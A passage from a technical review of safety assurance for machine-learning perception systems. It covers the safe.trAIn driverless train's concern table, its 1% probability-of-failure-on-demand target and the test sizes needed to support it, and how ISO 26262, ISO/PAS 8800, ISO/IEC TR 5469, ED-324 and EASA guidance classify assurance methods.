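A simple way to compare the distributions is to add up the differences and halve the result, which gives a distance of (20 + 0 + 0 + 20) / 2 = 20%. The requirement sets a maximum for this distance, though Schnitzer and colleagues leave the choice of distance measure open. A large distance is a reason to distrust the synthetic images, but it doesn't prove that they are unsuitable, because the units that respond differently may have little influence on where the network finds the track.

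Both comparisons work only if the two sets are alike in other ways. If it rains in half the synthetic images but in none of the real ones, the developers may be measuring the effect of rain. The comparisons are hardest to make for the scenes that matter most, those of accidents. Developers need synthetic images of accidents because they have hardly any real ones, so they have almost nothing to compare them with.

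### Robustness without attackers

Schnitzer and colleagues list six kinds of natural disturbance from the train's ODD: sensor noise, poor lighting, dirt or damage on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes to the image. For each one, developers alter real images, for instance by reducing the brightness, and the detector must reach a minimum score on them. The minimum can depend on how likely and how dangerous the disturbance is. Because no such list is certain to be complete, developers also search for other changes that make the detector fail, a step Schnitzer and colleagues call counterfactual analysis.

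The altered images are partly synthetic. Artificial fog may affect the network differently from real fog, so the evidence for robustness depends on the evidence about synthetic data. Filtering the table for "lack of robustness" would hide this connection, because the table has no column for dependencies between rows.

Schnitzer and colleagues exclude attacks because the system's risk analysis found it extremely unlikely that anyone would create adversarial images to mislead the train. They add that researchers still disagree about how useful it is to test and train networks against such images. The power-grid example excludes attacks for a similar reason.

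Recording the exclusion in the table is better than leaving the row out, because a reviewer can find the argument and challenge it. But the requirement is only that a team of experts approve the argument. Unlike a "yes" in the row on natural disturbances, which means that the detector passed a test, a "yes" in this row means that the experts agreed. If vandals later started sticking misleading patterns beside railway lines, this "yes" would no longer be valid, even though the detector had not changed.

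### Missing thresholds and missing concerns

Schnitzer and colleagues leave a number unspecified in seven of the ten requirements, such as the share of labels to inspect or the lowest acceptable score in fog. They argue that no single value suits every application, and leave the choice to a team of experts. They also warn that a precise threshold for one component can create false confidence, because its effect on the whole train's safety may be unclear.

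So the table shows where a team has to decide how much is enough, but not how much that is. The requirements call for thresholds to be set in advance. Otherwise, a team could wait for the results and then choose a limit for fog that the detector had met.

The table doesn't solve the problem of completeness either. Teams can add concerns as they discover them, but they can't show that none are missing. Breaking a concern down into goals creates the same problem, since the goals may not cover all of it. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that any safety case that works from general claims down to details has the same weakness.

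Comparing lists from different sources can at least reveal some of the gaps. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the EU AI Act's articles on high-risk systems into 87 requirements and derives from them a list of 40 sources of risk, described as a minimum. Some of these sources, such as people trusting a system too much, aren't among safe.trAIn's 22 concerns, though too much trust could affect staff in a train's control centre. safe.trAIn's list also includes concerns that the list from the Act lacks, such as synthetic data and data drift. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues leave a systematic comparison with other lists to future work.

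To test how consistently people apply the categories, four raters decided whether each of the 87 requirements concerned a process, a document or a risk specific to AI. Their agreement on the AI-specific category was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters all worked at the same institution and had similar training, so people from different fields might agree less.

The Act's list includes adversarial inputs, the risk that the track detector's table excludes. In the keynote *safe.trAIn*, Zeller (2025), a Siemens engineer on the project, mentions high-risk applications under the Act among the challenges for AI on railways. The project may therefore have to justify ignoring attackers to a regulator as well as to its own experts.

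### A limit of 1% failures on demand

According to Zeller, the project's target was for the perception system as a whole to fail in no more than 1% of the cases in which a person or a heavy obstacle is on the track. Each such case is a demand on the system, and engineers call the failure rate the probability of failure on demand (PFD). If a train encountered an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, a PFD of 1% would mean one missed obstacle in 100,000 hours on average.

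Zeller equates the PFD with the share of obstacles the system misses, where $TP$ is the number it detects and $FN$ the number it misses:

$$\mathrm{PFD} = 1-\text{recall} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN}$$

False alarms don't appear in this formula. A train that braked all the time would have a PFD of zero, so engineers need a separate limit on unnecessary braking.

The project explains the origin of the 1% in two ways. Zeller presents it as part of a comparison with a human driver, aiming to be "overall as good as driver". *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) describes it as the result of an explicit risk estimate. Under EU railway rules, these are different ways to justify a target. Both descriptions refer to earlier risk analyses, and Zeller mentions the ATO-Risk project by name. According to *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key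 to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025), the ATO-Risk report contains a table of human error probabilities for different cases of obstacle detection.

The difference matters because data on drivers could change the target. Thomas and Conrad say that a simple approach assumes one human error in 1,000 hours, which leads to strict requirements for the machine. They also cite a study of accidents which found that drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, because they often had little chance to detect the obstacle and react in time. This figure can't be compared directly with a PFD of 1%, because it measures collisions avoided rather than obstacles seen. But it suggests that a fair comparison should consider whether the train can still stop, not only whether someone notices the obstacle.

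### How many tests would support the limit?

Unlike the missing thresholds for the track detector, a limit of 1% makes it possible to calculate the size of a test. Suppose the true PFD is exactly 1%. The probability that the system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is then $0.99^n$. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

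The team therefore needs 299 tests without a failure, or 473 if the system fails once. The team should decide before testing starts whether to allow one failure. Otherwise it could keep adding tests until the result happened to look good.

A system that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail such a test. This table shows the chance of passing all 299 tests for different true failure rates.

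| True PFD | Chance of no failure in 299 tests |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |

Developers who want a good chance of passing therefore need a system that is about ten times better than the limit.

Getting 299 images is easy, but successive video frames aren't independent tests. A camera that takes ten pictures a second records 300 frames of a person who stands on the track for half a minute. If the person's dark coat blends into the background, the detector may miss them in nearly all the frames.

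A standard correction from survey statistics shows how little the extra frames add. If $m$ frames come from one scene and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent tests. With 300 frames and a correlation of 0.9, this is 300 / 270.1, or about 1.1. The 300 frames provide barely more evidence than a single frame. Zeller's slides accordingly propose measuring recall on a set of scenarios. The team then has to define what counts as a failure in a scenario, for example that the system doesn't report the person early enough for the train to brake.

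The scenarios also have to reflect what trains encounter. The project has separate safety objectives for people and for heavy obstacles, and showing a PFD below 1% for both would take 598 tests in total without a failure. The team cannot reuse scenarios after using their results to improve the network.

Few of these tests can involve real people on real tracks, so the project built a virtual test field, a simulator in which engineers can run many dangerous scenes. Engineers can then run enough tests, but the results apply to a real train only if the system responds to simulated scenes as it would to real ones.

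### Why the architecture has to do the rest

Thomas and Conrad doubt that improving and testing a single network can make it safe enough for most safety-critical uses. They draw on earlier work in aviation to examine three things that standards expect of ordinary software.

Two of these, tracing each requirement to lines of code and checking the software by reading it, cannot be done with a network's weights. Testing can replace some of the reading.

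The third is test coverage. In an ordinary program, engineers check that their tests have run every part of the code, because a part that never runs may contain an unintended function. A neural network does almost the same calculations for every image, so a single random picture can run nearly all of its code. The test then meets the usual measure of coverage, but the engineers still know almost nothing about what the network will do with the next picture.

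Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the ODD into many very small parts, called micro-ODDs, such as a person standing on a straight track in light rain at dusk. Engineers can check that the training data include this situation and test the network on it. They could then trace a requirement to particular data and tests, though not to particular weights. Methods that explain a network's output might eventually connect the requirement to parts of the network too. Code coverage would still have no accepted substitute.

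With these measures and good training data, Thomas and Conrad expect a learned component to reach "basic integrity" or perhaps safety integrity level (SIL) 1. Railway engineers grade safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding, and basic integrity is below SIL 1. The risk analysis they cite requires SIL 1 or SIL 2 for automated driving functions, and SIL 3 in exceptional cases, so the surrounding system has to make up any shortfall.

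They reach this conclusion by argument rather than by measuring failure rates, which are hard to find. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, limits its design to 120 km/h because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection at higher speeds. So the exact level a single network can reach remains a matter of judgement.

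The safe.trAIn design follows the same approach. It has cameras, lidar and satellite positioning, and combines learned object detectors with one that uses no AI. Monitors check the components while the train runs. Two detectors that each miss 10% of obstacles could together meet the 1% limit, but only if their errors are independent. If fog or darkness makes the second detector miss 30% of the obstacles that the first one misses, the two together miss 3%.

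Extra object detectors don't protect against every error. Suppose the track detector places the track two metres too far to the left. The system might then treat a person on the real track as standing safely beside it, however many detectors had found that person. The design also includes a digital map and the train's position, which provide other information about where the track is. To judge whether the track detector's errors are acceptable, engineers need to know how often the map would reveal them, which the IoU score in the table of concerns doesn't measure.

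For this reason, the table is only one part of the project's safety case. Schnitzer and colleagues state that addressing the concerns doesn't estimate how likely the system is to cause harm. Zeller lists the concerns under development processes, the first of five "pillars". The others are redundancy, understanding why the system produces its outputs, testing, and monitoring in operation.

To check what the track detector relies on, engineers compute a heat map of the pixels that influenced its output, keep the most influential ones and calculate their IoU with the labelled track. A low IoU may mean the network relies on something else, such as a row of masts beside the line. It could also mean the network makes sensible use of the surroundings, so an expert still has to interpret the result. Zeller describes the method as a baseline for further work.

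### What the project achieved

*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reviews all 22 concerns for the train's obstacle detection. This table groups them by result.

| Result | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Data methods available | Discriminatory bias, inaccurate labels, unrepresentative data, poor data splits |
| Model tests available | Over- and underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness |
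| Reviews and documents available | ODD specification, performance requirements, development documents, transparency, data sources, understanding of the data, design choices |
| System tests and established practice available | Hardware, integration, operational data |
| Mitigation not demonstrated | Synthetic data, rare or ambiguous cases, uncertainty, data drift |
| Judged irrelevant | Concept drift |

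For 17 of the 22 concerns, Zeller and Schnitzer name methods they consider suitable. They don't report thresholds or test scores, so the paper shows that a team could gather evidence on these concerns but not that the obstacle detector met its requirements.

The four concerns remain open for different reasons. For synthetic data, the project had the comparisons of performance and neuron activations, but couldn't show that the gap between synthetic and real images was harmless. Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that has shown this. The project didn't address uncertainty. Methods for detecting data drift exist, but the project didn't apply them to the train.

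For rare cases, Zeller and Schnitzer want a way to find the difficult situations within the ODD and a reliable detector for unfamiliar ones. Fraunhofer IKS developed a candidate detector, PROWL, during the project. It stores typical features of each kind of object in the ODD and flags anything that doesn't match them. In Zeller's examples, it flags a shopping trolley and a signal box, which the ODD doesn't include, and part of a person in an unusual pose. These examples show that the method can work, but they don't measure how often it misses something.

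The unresolved concern about synthetic data also weakens the evidence from the robustness tests and the virtual test field. Until someone can show how far synthetic results apply to real trains, 299 successful simulations would be stronger evidence about the simulator than about the railway.

Concept drift means that the right answer for the same input changes over time. Zeller and Schnitzer dismiss it because people won't evolve noticeably during the life of a train. Their argument is convincing for people but less so for objects, because a railway company could decide that trains should also stop for objects they had previously been allowed to hit. The right response to the same picture would then change.

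According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*, the project also produced reusable results, including a safety case in a standard graphical notation and DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a published specification for describing railway ODDs. Project partners from the TÜV inspection companies prepared a conceptual assessment. DIN, the German standards institute, describes the driverless system as a concept validated in the virtual test field. Zeller's summary, from two days after the project ended, gives the PFD of about 1% as a target and reports no measured value.

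## How published standards sort the methods

The safety integrity levels that railway engineers use, SIL 1 to SIL 4, come from IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) explains that several industries have adapted this standard and that ISO 26262 is the car industry's version. Both standards list methods in tables by development phase and recommend each method more or less strongly depending on the integrity level.

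### Methods graded by integrity level

Car engineers call the levels from A to D automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), and D is the most demanding. The safety goal for a hazard inherits the hazard's level, and so do all the requirements engineers derive from the goal. If software has to meet one of these requirements, the team looks up the level in the tables of Part 6, which covers software. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, reproduce the table on handling errors:

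| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery, such as repeating a calculation | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation (keeping the most important functions running) | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended", and "o" means no recommendation for or against. A team with an ASIL B requirement can therefore leave out redundancy without going against the table's recommendations, but a team with an ASIL D requirement would need a good reason to do so.

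The tables in published standards sort methods by phase and risk, and have no column for safety concerns. They are based on the idea that software has acceptably few dangerous faults if engineers develop it rigorously enough. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) say in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that this approach focuses on rigorous development rather than on measuring an error rate. It suits ordinary programs better than learned components, which almost always make some errors.

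### How many methods carry over to neural networks

Salay and Czarnecki count 83 software methods in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 and divide them into 16 categories. Grouping the categories by how they deal with faults gives these totals:

| Role | Methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing faults | 32 | Naming conventions, limits on complexity |
| Finding faults by verification | 15 | Walk-throughs, static code analysis |
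| Finding faults by testing | 26 | Fault injection, code coverage |
| Tolerating faults | 10 | Graceful degradation, redundancy |

Learned components cause two problems for these methods, the missing specification and the unreadable weights. Salay and Czarnecki calculate how much verification and testing would suffer from each problem alone. Their score for an ASIL $a$ is the share of methods that still work, with the highly recommended ones counted double:

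$$S(a)=\frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_m R(m,a)}$$

$C(m)$ is 1 if method $m$ still works and 0 if it doesn't. $R(m,a)$ is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. The error-handling table can illustrate the weighting, although the published scores don't cover it. If only graceful degradation and redundancy still worked, the score would be 1/3 at ASIL A and 4/6 at ASIL D.

These are the average scores over the four levels:

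| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Full specification, but people can't interpret the component | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A DNN for pedestrian detection has both problems, and there is no score for that combination. The combined score can't exceed the lower figure in each column, because a method that fails under either problem also fails when both are present. At most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods, by weight, therefore still work. The scores depend on one team's judgement of which methods still work, so another team might get different figures.

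The 2017 paper finds that about 40% of the 34 techniques for individual software units don't apply to learned components. One is the rule against using the same variable name for several purposes, which has no equivalent in a network. Walk-throughs need adapting, but fault injection works directly, since engineers can break links in the network or change weights at random. Many highly recommended techniques also apply unchanged, but mostly at the lower ASILs, so they offer the least help at the highest risk levels.

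This earlier paper lists 75 techniques, while the later one lists 83. The earlier count probably leaves out the later list's eight coding guidelines, since the totals differ by eight and both papers have 34 techniques at unit level.

To fill the gaps, Salay and Czarnecki propose new requirements. The first is to use machine learning only where engineers can't acceptably program the function. Engineers could program a system to detect any obstacle within 10 metres, using lidar and radar, but not one to recognise pedestrians. For pedestrians, they should write the strongest partial specification they can, such as a rule that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall, together with requirements for the data. They can use such a rule in several phases, to check data, choose a type of model, train it, verify it and reject implausible outputs on the road.

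The existing requirement that unit tests demonstrate the specified function becomes much harder to meet, because programmers can't correct every known error as they can in ordinary software. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that engineers must carefully assess every failure on the test set, whatever the ASIL. On this reading, SMIRK's developers would have to assess each of the 2,927 pedestrians their detector missed, even though the detector met its limit.

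Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should specify the purpose of a technique rather than the technique itself. For example, it could require accepted ways of making a component easier to understand, and a team could then choose one that suits a neural network.

### ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, also has no fixed list of methods. It sets out principles for a project-specific assurance argument, so a team that follows it has to explain why its methods are enough for its own system. According to the introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable risk.

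The specification applies to safety-related systems with AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. It focuses on machine learning in general rather than the details of deep neural networks. It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies. It also covers some uses of AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine control unit that optimises its own performance. The engineers responsible for the whole vehicle still carry out the hazard analysis.

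The main clauses follow the work of a project. The examples in this table come from SMIRK, matched to the clauses by heading.

| Clause | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Safety management and life cycle | Planning who repeats the tests after retraining |
| 8 | Assurance argument | The safety case with its 34 documents and other items |
| 9 | Safety requirements | The limit of 7% missed pedestrians |
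| 10 | AI technology, architecture and development measures | The choice of network design |
| 11 | Data | Images of people at every pace from standing to running |
| 12 | Verification and validation | The test on 92,592 images |
| 13 | Safety analysis | Examining why the network misses people at the edge of the picture |
| 14 | Measures during operation | The anomaly check |
| 15 | Confidence in software tools | Checking the software that trains the network |

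Some methods fit more than one clause. Engineers choose an anomaly check as part of the architecture, which clause 10 covers, but the check runs during operation.

Datasets have their own life cycle in clause 11. Engineers analyse how a dataset could affect safety, write requirements for it, then design, produce, verify, validate and maintain it. For a pedestrian detector, the safety analysis might identify a lack of images of half-hidden people as a danger, and the requirements could then specify how many to include. SMIRK's requirements did not specify this. Maintenance also covers images collected after the car goes on sale.

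The ISO specification deals with three sources of unsafe behaviour: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. A detector that misses a person in unusual clothes has an output insufficiency. A programming mistake that shifts every bounding box to the left is a systematic error, and a memory cell that fails and corrupts a weight is a random hardware error. The specification also has a section on classifying errors by their effect on safety.

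For the operation stage, Clause 14 covers technical safety measures in the car, guidance for safe use, and preventing misuse. It also covers collecting data from cars on the road, assessing new risks, and retraining, revalidating and reapproving the network. Engineers re-evaluate the assurance argument periodically.

Abrecht and colleagues credit Bosch's 2020 list with influencing the specification, but the specification's contents list and introduction don't use the term "safety concern". The nearest equivalent is a section on "root cause classes", part of a causal model for the sources of functional insufficiencies. Bosch's model also begins with an underlying cause, but this shared way of reasoning about failures is weaker evidence of influence than a shared list of concerns would be. The specification also has a section on categories of evidence, the subject of Burton's scheme.

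### Grading AI by use and technology

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report for all industries. It covers three situations:

- AI carries out a safety function, such as detecting pedestrians for an emergency brake.
- A conventional safety function protects people from equipment that AI controls, such as a programmed speed limiter on a robot.
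- Engineers use AI to develop a safety function, for example to generate test cases.

The report classifies AI by usage level and technology class, as ISO summarises in the introduction to its road-vehicle specification. The usage level depends on the task the AI performs. The technology class depends on how complex the problem is and how far engineers can use existing standards to show that the technology is safe enough. Class I covers technology for which existing standards are sufficient on their own. A small decision tree might qualify, because engineers can measure its branch coverage much as they would for a program. A DNN for pedestrian detection is unlikely to qualify, because few of the older verification methods work on it.

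The technology class is a single grade for the question that Salay and Czarnecki examined separately for each method. Neither grade directly measures how much harm a failure could cause, so a team still needs an integrity level from a functional safety standard.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts much of the report's framework but doesn't use its classes and levels. It does distinguish AI that performs a function from AI that serves as a safety mechanism. In SMIRK, the pedestrian detector performs a function, and the second network, which the anomaly check uses, serves as a safety mechanism. A team that assigned safety requirements only to the detector would overlook the second network, whose errors can also make the car ignore a pedestrian.

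A successor to TR 5469, TS 22440, is in preparation. TR 5469 describes available methods, whereas the first part of TS 22440 will contain requirements on methods, processes and architectures. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, this part covers the same three situations and also the use of AI to verify safety functions. Engineers are supposed to use it together with existing functional safety standards. The second part will give guidance on the same subjects, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and the third will give examples. The published scopes mention neither usage levels nor technology classes.

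### Aviation's upper limit

Aviation engineers also grade functions by the consequences of failure, but their development assurance levels (DALs) run in the opposite direction from ASILs, with A the most demanding and E the least. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic management. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their talk about the seventh draft, describes how the draft uses these levels.

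Engineers first assess the hazards of the function. If the assessment calls for a level above DAL C, or above the equivalent limits for air traffic systems, they can't use the standard. Otherwise, the effect of a failure on safety determines which development objectives they must meet and what evidence they must produce. The first edition also covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service.

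In the ISO 26262 tables, a higher level brings stronger recommendations and sometimes additional methods. The aviation draft, by contrast, would not apply to a DAL A function, however many tests or monitors were added. SAE International and EUROCAE justify this limit by the uncertainties of a new technology. The limit is a cautious starting point and does not rest on a finding that learned components have unacceptable failure rates above DAL C.

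The draft also requires teams to define a "machine learning constituent", a bounded set of one or more models together with the data processing they need in operation. For a pedestrian detector, this would include the software that resizes the camera image. A team that tested only the network could miss an error in the resizing.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency adds a grade for the human role. EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels:

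| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without direct interaction with users or a link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists people |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time |

EASA wants the amount of evidence a team provides to match both the safety risk and how far people rely on the AI, so the level of automation alone doesn't determine it. For example, an AI tool might look for cracks in photographs of engine parts. If an inspector independently checks every photograph, the tool may not need formal qualification. If the inspector looks only at photographs the tool has flagged, a crack the tool misses could go unnoticed, and EASA would expect qualification in line with the risk. The tool is the same in both cases, so a classification based only on the technology would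 not show the difference.

### Status in October 2026

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024; marked for revision |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| EASA's AI concept paper | Issue 2 published in March 2024; Issue 3 proposed in June 2026 |
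| EASA's detailed specifications on trustworthy AI | Proposed in November 2025 |

The comment period on a committee draft of the third part of TS 22440 closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The text may still change.

The aviation standard has been delayed repeatedly. Thomas and Conrad report an original target of late 2024, and the 2025 talk gave June 2026. SAE's first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives the current target and also lists a separate report on reinforcement learning, planned for mid-2027.

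The proposed third issue of EASA's guidance adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. The proposed specifications respond to the EU AI Act. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to incorporate the specifications into the rules for each area of aviation.

Railways have less published guidance. Thomas and Conrad note that the railway software standard EN 50716 mentions AI but does not explain how to use or certify it.

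### Choosing methods by risk

Most research schemes don't grade methods by the severity of a failure. In Bosch's 2020 grid, a pedestrian detector has the same crosses whether it dims the headlights or triggers an emergency brake. Under ISO 26262, the two functions could have different ASILs, and the team would then have to work more rigorously on the brake. The train project is a partial exception because it suggests that more experts should approve design choices in more critical applications.

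Leaving out severity makes a research scheme easier to reuse. A network can be equally brittle in two cars where its failures would differ in severity, and the same tests can reveal the brittleness. But the scheme doesn't help a team decide how much testing each car needs, or whether testing is enough without a second sensor.

Adding an ASIL column to Bosch's grid would not solve this, because someone would still have to decide, for example, whether adversarial training should be "recommended" at ASIL B and "highly recommended" at ASIL D. Safety standards usually collect established good practice, but Salay and Czarnecki describe safety-related machine learning as immature compared with ordinary software development. Readers could therefore take the ratings to mean that more is known about the methods than actually is. ISO/PAS 8800 avoids this problem by calling for an argument, but its users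 then have to judge how strong the argument must be.

Grading methods by risk also depends on rating the risk correctly. Qualcomm's two analyses of hands-off driving judged the same hazard very differently. Under ISO 26262 it was rated only QM, which is below ASIL A. The standard's software tables contain no safety recommendations for that level, so a team that chose its methods only by ASIL would have had no reason to examine the perception software more closely.

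## Five methods placed in every scheme

A company that builds one pedestrian detector may have to file the same work several times. Its auditors may want the clauses of ISO/PAS 8800, its safety argument may follow Bosch's concerns, and its document system may follow the V-model. Five methods show how well these filings match:

- a label audit, in which people check a sample of the labels
- adversarial training, which uses images altered to raise the loss
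- calibration, which corrects confidence scores to match the observed accuracy
- a runtime monitor for unfamiliar inputs
- a test set derived from a hazard analysis

Some of the publications that present the seven schemes name these methods. The other entries in this table are based on the category definitions, so another reader might place a few of them differently.

| Scheme | Label audit | Adversarial training | Calibration | Monitor | Hazard-derived tests |
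|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch's lists (concern) | Poor labels, unrepresentative data | Brittleness | Unreliable confidence and four others | Poor coverage, shift over time, domain mismatch | Rare situations, unrepresentative data, brittleness |
| Ashmore and colleagues (stage: property) | Data management: accurate | Data management or model learning: robust | Deployment: tolerated | Deployment: fit for purpose, tolerated | Verification: comprehensive, contextually relevant |
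| Schwalbe and Schels (phase) | No clear place | Development | Development | Requirements only | Verification or validation |
| Houben and colleagues (family) | Dataset optimisation, at a stretch | Adversarial attacks, dataset optimisation | Uncertainty | Verification, dataset optimisation | Verification |
| Schwalbe's talk (target; stage) | Data collection; learning content | Training; learning goal | Training; post-processing | System input; monitoring | Testing; verification and validation |
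| Driverless train (concern) | Inaccurate labels | Lack of robustness, but attacks excluded | Uncertainty, not addressed | Rare cases and data drift, not demonstrated | Lack of robustness, rare cases |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (clause) | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 and 14 | 12 and 13 |

### Why the entries differ

The label audit has no clear place in the V-model survey because that scheme keeps the phases of conventional software, which has no labels. ISO/PAS 8800 gives datasets a life cycle with its own verification step, so an audit counts as verification, but it stays in the clause on data, where the people who manage the labels will look for it.

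In every scheme that records a purpose for adversarial training, that purpose is robustness. The schemes differ on whether it changes the data or the training, which depends on whether developers store the altered images. They also separate safety from security differently. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, exclude security from their review because it is an issue for all software, but they call adversarial attacks the most notorious examples of poor robustness and discuss defences at length. The train project also lists robustness as a concern, but excludes attacks from it.

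Calibration, like other confidence estimates, is placed under development in schemes that record when a method is built and under deployment in those that record when it is used. Tambon and colleagues group calibration with the detection of unfamiliar inputs under uncertainty, because engineers often treat a network's uncertainty as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Schwalbe's scheme separates them. Grouping them helps an engineer choose a technique, since both may use the same calculation, while separating them helps with planning the system, because a monitor also needs a threshold and a reaction.

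A monitor's category is a poor guide to how well researchers have tested it. They usually check whether a monitor can tell the images of one dataset from those of a completely different one, such as handwritten digits from printed letters. Tambon and colleagues point out that the second dataset may not represent all the unfamiliar inputs a system will meet. A safety case needs a limit on how often the monitor fails to raise an alarm when the network is wrong about an unfamiliar input. In 2021, Tambon and colleagues knew of no method that guaranteed such a limit.

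The hazard-derived test set can be classed as verification or validation because the words have several meanings. Schwalbe and Schels use "validation" for the search for missing requirements and test cases, so deriving the tests is validation and running them is verification. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella et al., 2023) uses the definitions of IEC 61508, in which validation means examining evidence, such as test results, to confirm that the system meets its specification. Under that definition, running the tests could also count as validation. A team can avoid the confusion by recording two activities, "hazard analysis" and "tests from the hazard analysis". ISO/PAS 8800 already separates them, with safety analysis in clause 13 and testing in clause 12.

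### Aligning the names of the stages

*Output Type Before Quality*, by Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA (2026), combines the V-model of ISO 26262, the AMLAS process and the SOTIF process into seven stages. The last column of this table lists these stages beside the closest names in four of the other schemes.

| Work | Ashmore and colleagues | Schwalbe and Schels | Schwalbe's talk | ISO/PAS 8800 | Priyadershi and colleagues |
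|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards | None | None | None | Left to the vehicle's engineers | Hazard identification |
| Writing requirements | None | Requirements engineering | None | Clause 9 | Safety requirements definition |
| Preparing data | Data management | None of its own | Learning content | Clause 11 | Data management |
| Designing and training the network | Model learning | Development | Model prior, learning goal, training procedure, post-processing | Clause 10 | Model development |
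| Testing and proving | Model verification | Verification, validation | Verification and validation | Clause 12 | Model verification |
| Watching the system in use | Model deployment | None | Monitoring | Clause 14 | Runtime monitoring |
| Investigating accidents | Model deployment | None | None | Clause 14 | Incident investigation |

The schemes agree most on how to classify testing and least on how to classify the work before and after it. Three of them have no stage for finding hazards, so they have a place for a test set derived from a hazard analysis but not for the analysis itself.

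Priyadershi and colleagues split the last stage of AMLAS in two because monitoring and accident investigation need different evidence. A monitor has to warn while the car is moving, even if it can't identify what is wrong. Investigators have more time, but they need to find the cause. The seven stages still don't include one for integration, such as connecting the detector to the brake.

Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues compare a simplified V-model (specification, design, implementation, testing, validation) with a machine-learning life cycle (specification, data management, training, verification). Even a careful alignment of the stages doesn't show how differently the two processes work. They describe the V-model as driven by the specification and the machine-learning process as driven by data, because the training examples implicitly specify what the network should do.

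If the labels are part of the specification, auditing them is similar to reviewing the requirements. This suggests that the label audit belongs in the V-model phase where requirements are reviewed, and someone is usually already responsible for that review.

### Missing places and multiple places

Placing the five methods in the seven schemes shows that no scheme passes every test from the start of this reference. The V-model survey has no clear place for a label audit, and it includes a monitor only as a requirement. A scheme can also leave out a method because it excludes the method's purpose, as the train project does with adversarial training.

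The same problem arises when reviewers sort papers. Tambon and colleagues use six categories: robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning and direct certification (proposals for certifying a whole system). They put methods that fit none of these in a supplement. None of the six categories is about data, so a label audit would probably have gone in the supplement or under testing.

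Networks that keep learning on the road are another gap, since Schwalbe's stages assume that learning ends before the car drives. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues give such systems a category of their own, with five techniques for keeping them safe:

- A separate program checks every output.
- Engineers show that the learning procedure itself is safe.
- Engineers limit how far learning can change the system.
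- Engineers limit the force, energy or voltage the system can apply.
- The system switches only between configurations that engineers have assessed in advance.

Limiting a network to configurations assessed in advance removes most of the benefit of learning on the road, but it lets engineers test the network before release much as they would test an ordinary one.

The five methods more often fit several categories in a scheme than none, and each fits more than one category in at least one scheme. A count from a neighbouring field suggests that this is normal. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) sorts 355 papers about building agents from language models into five life-cycle stages. 121 of them (34%) contribute to at least two stages, and one fits none. A paper can contain several methods, so the share of individual methods that fit several stages may be lower.

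Classifying a method in several places does little harm if each place corresponds to a task, such as building a monitor under clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800 and reviewing its alarms under clause 14. Problems arise if a team records only one of these tasks and assumes it has covered the monitor.

### Whether people classify alike

In a direct test, several engineers would independently place the same methods in the same scheme. The closest evidence comes from related tasks. For example, the four raters of the EU AI Act's requirements reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.61 on one category.

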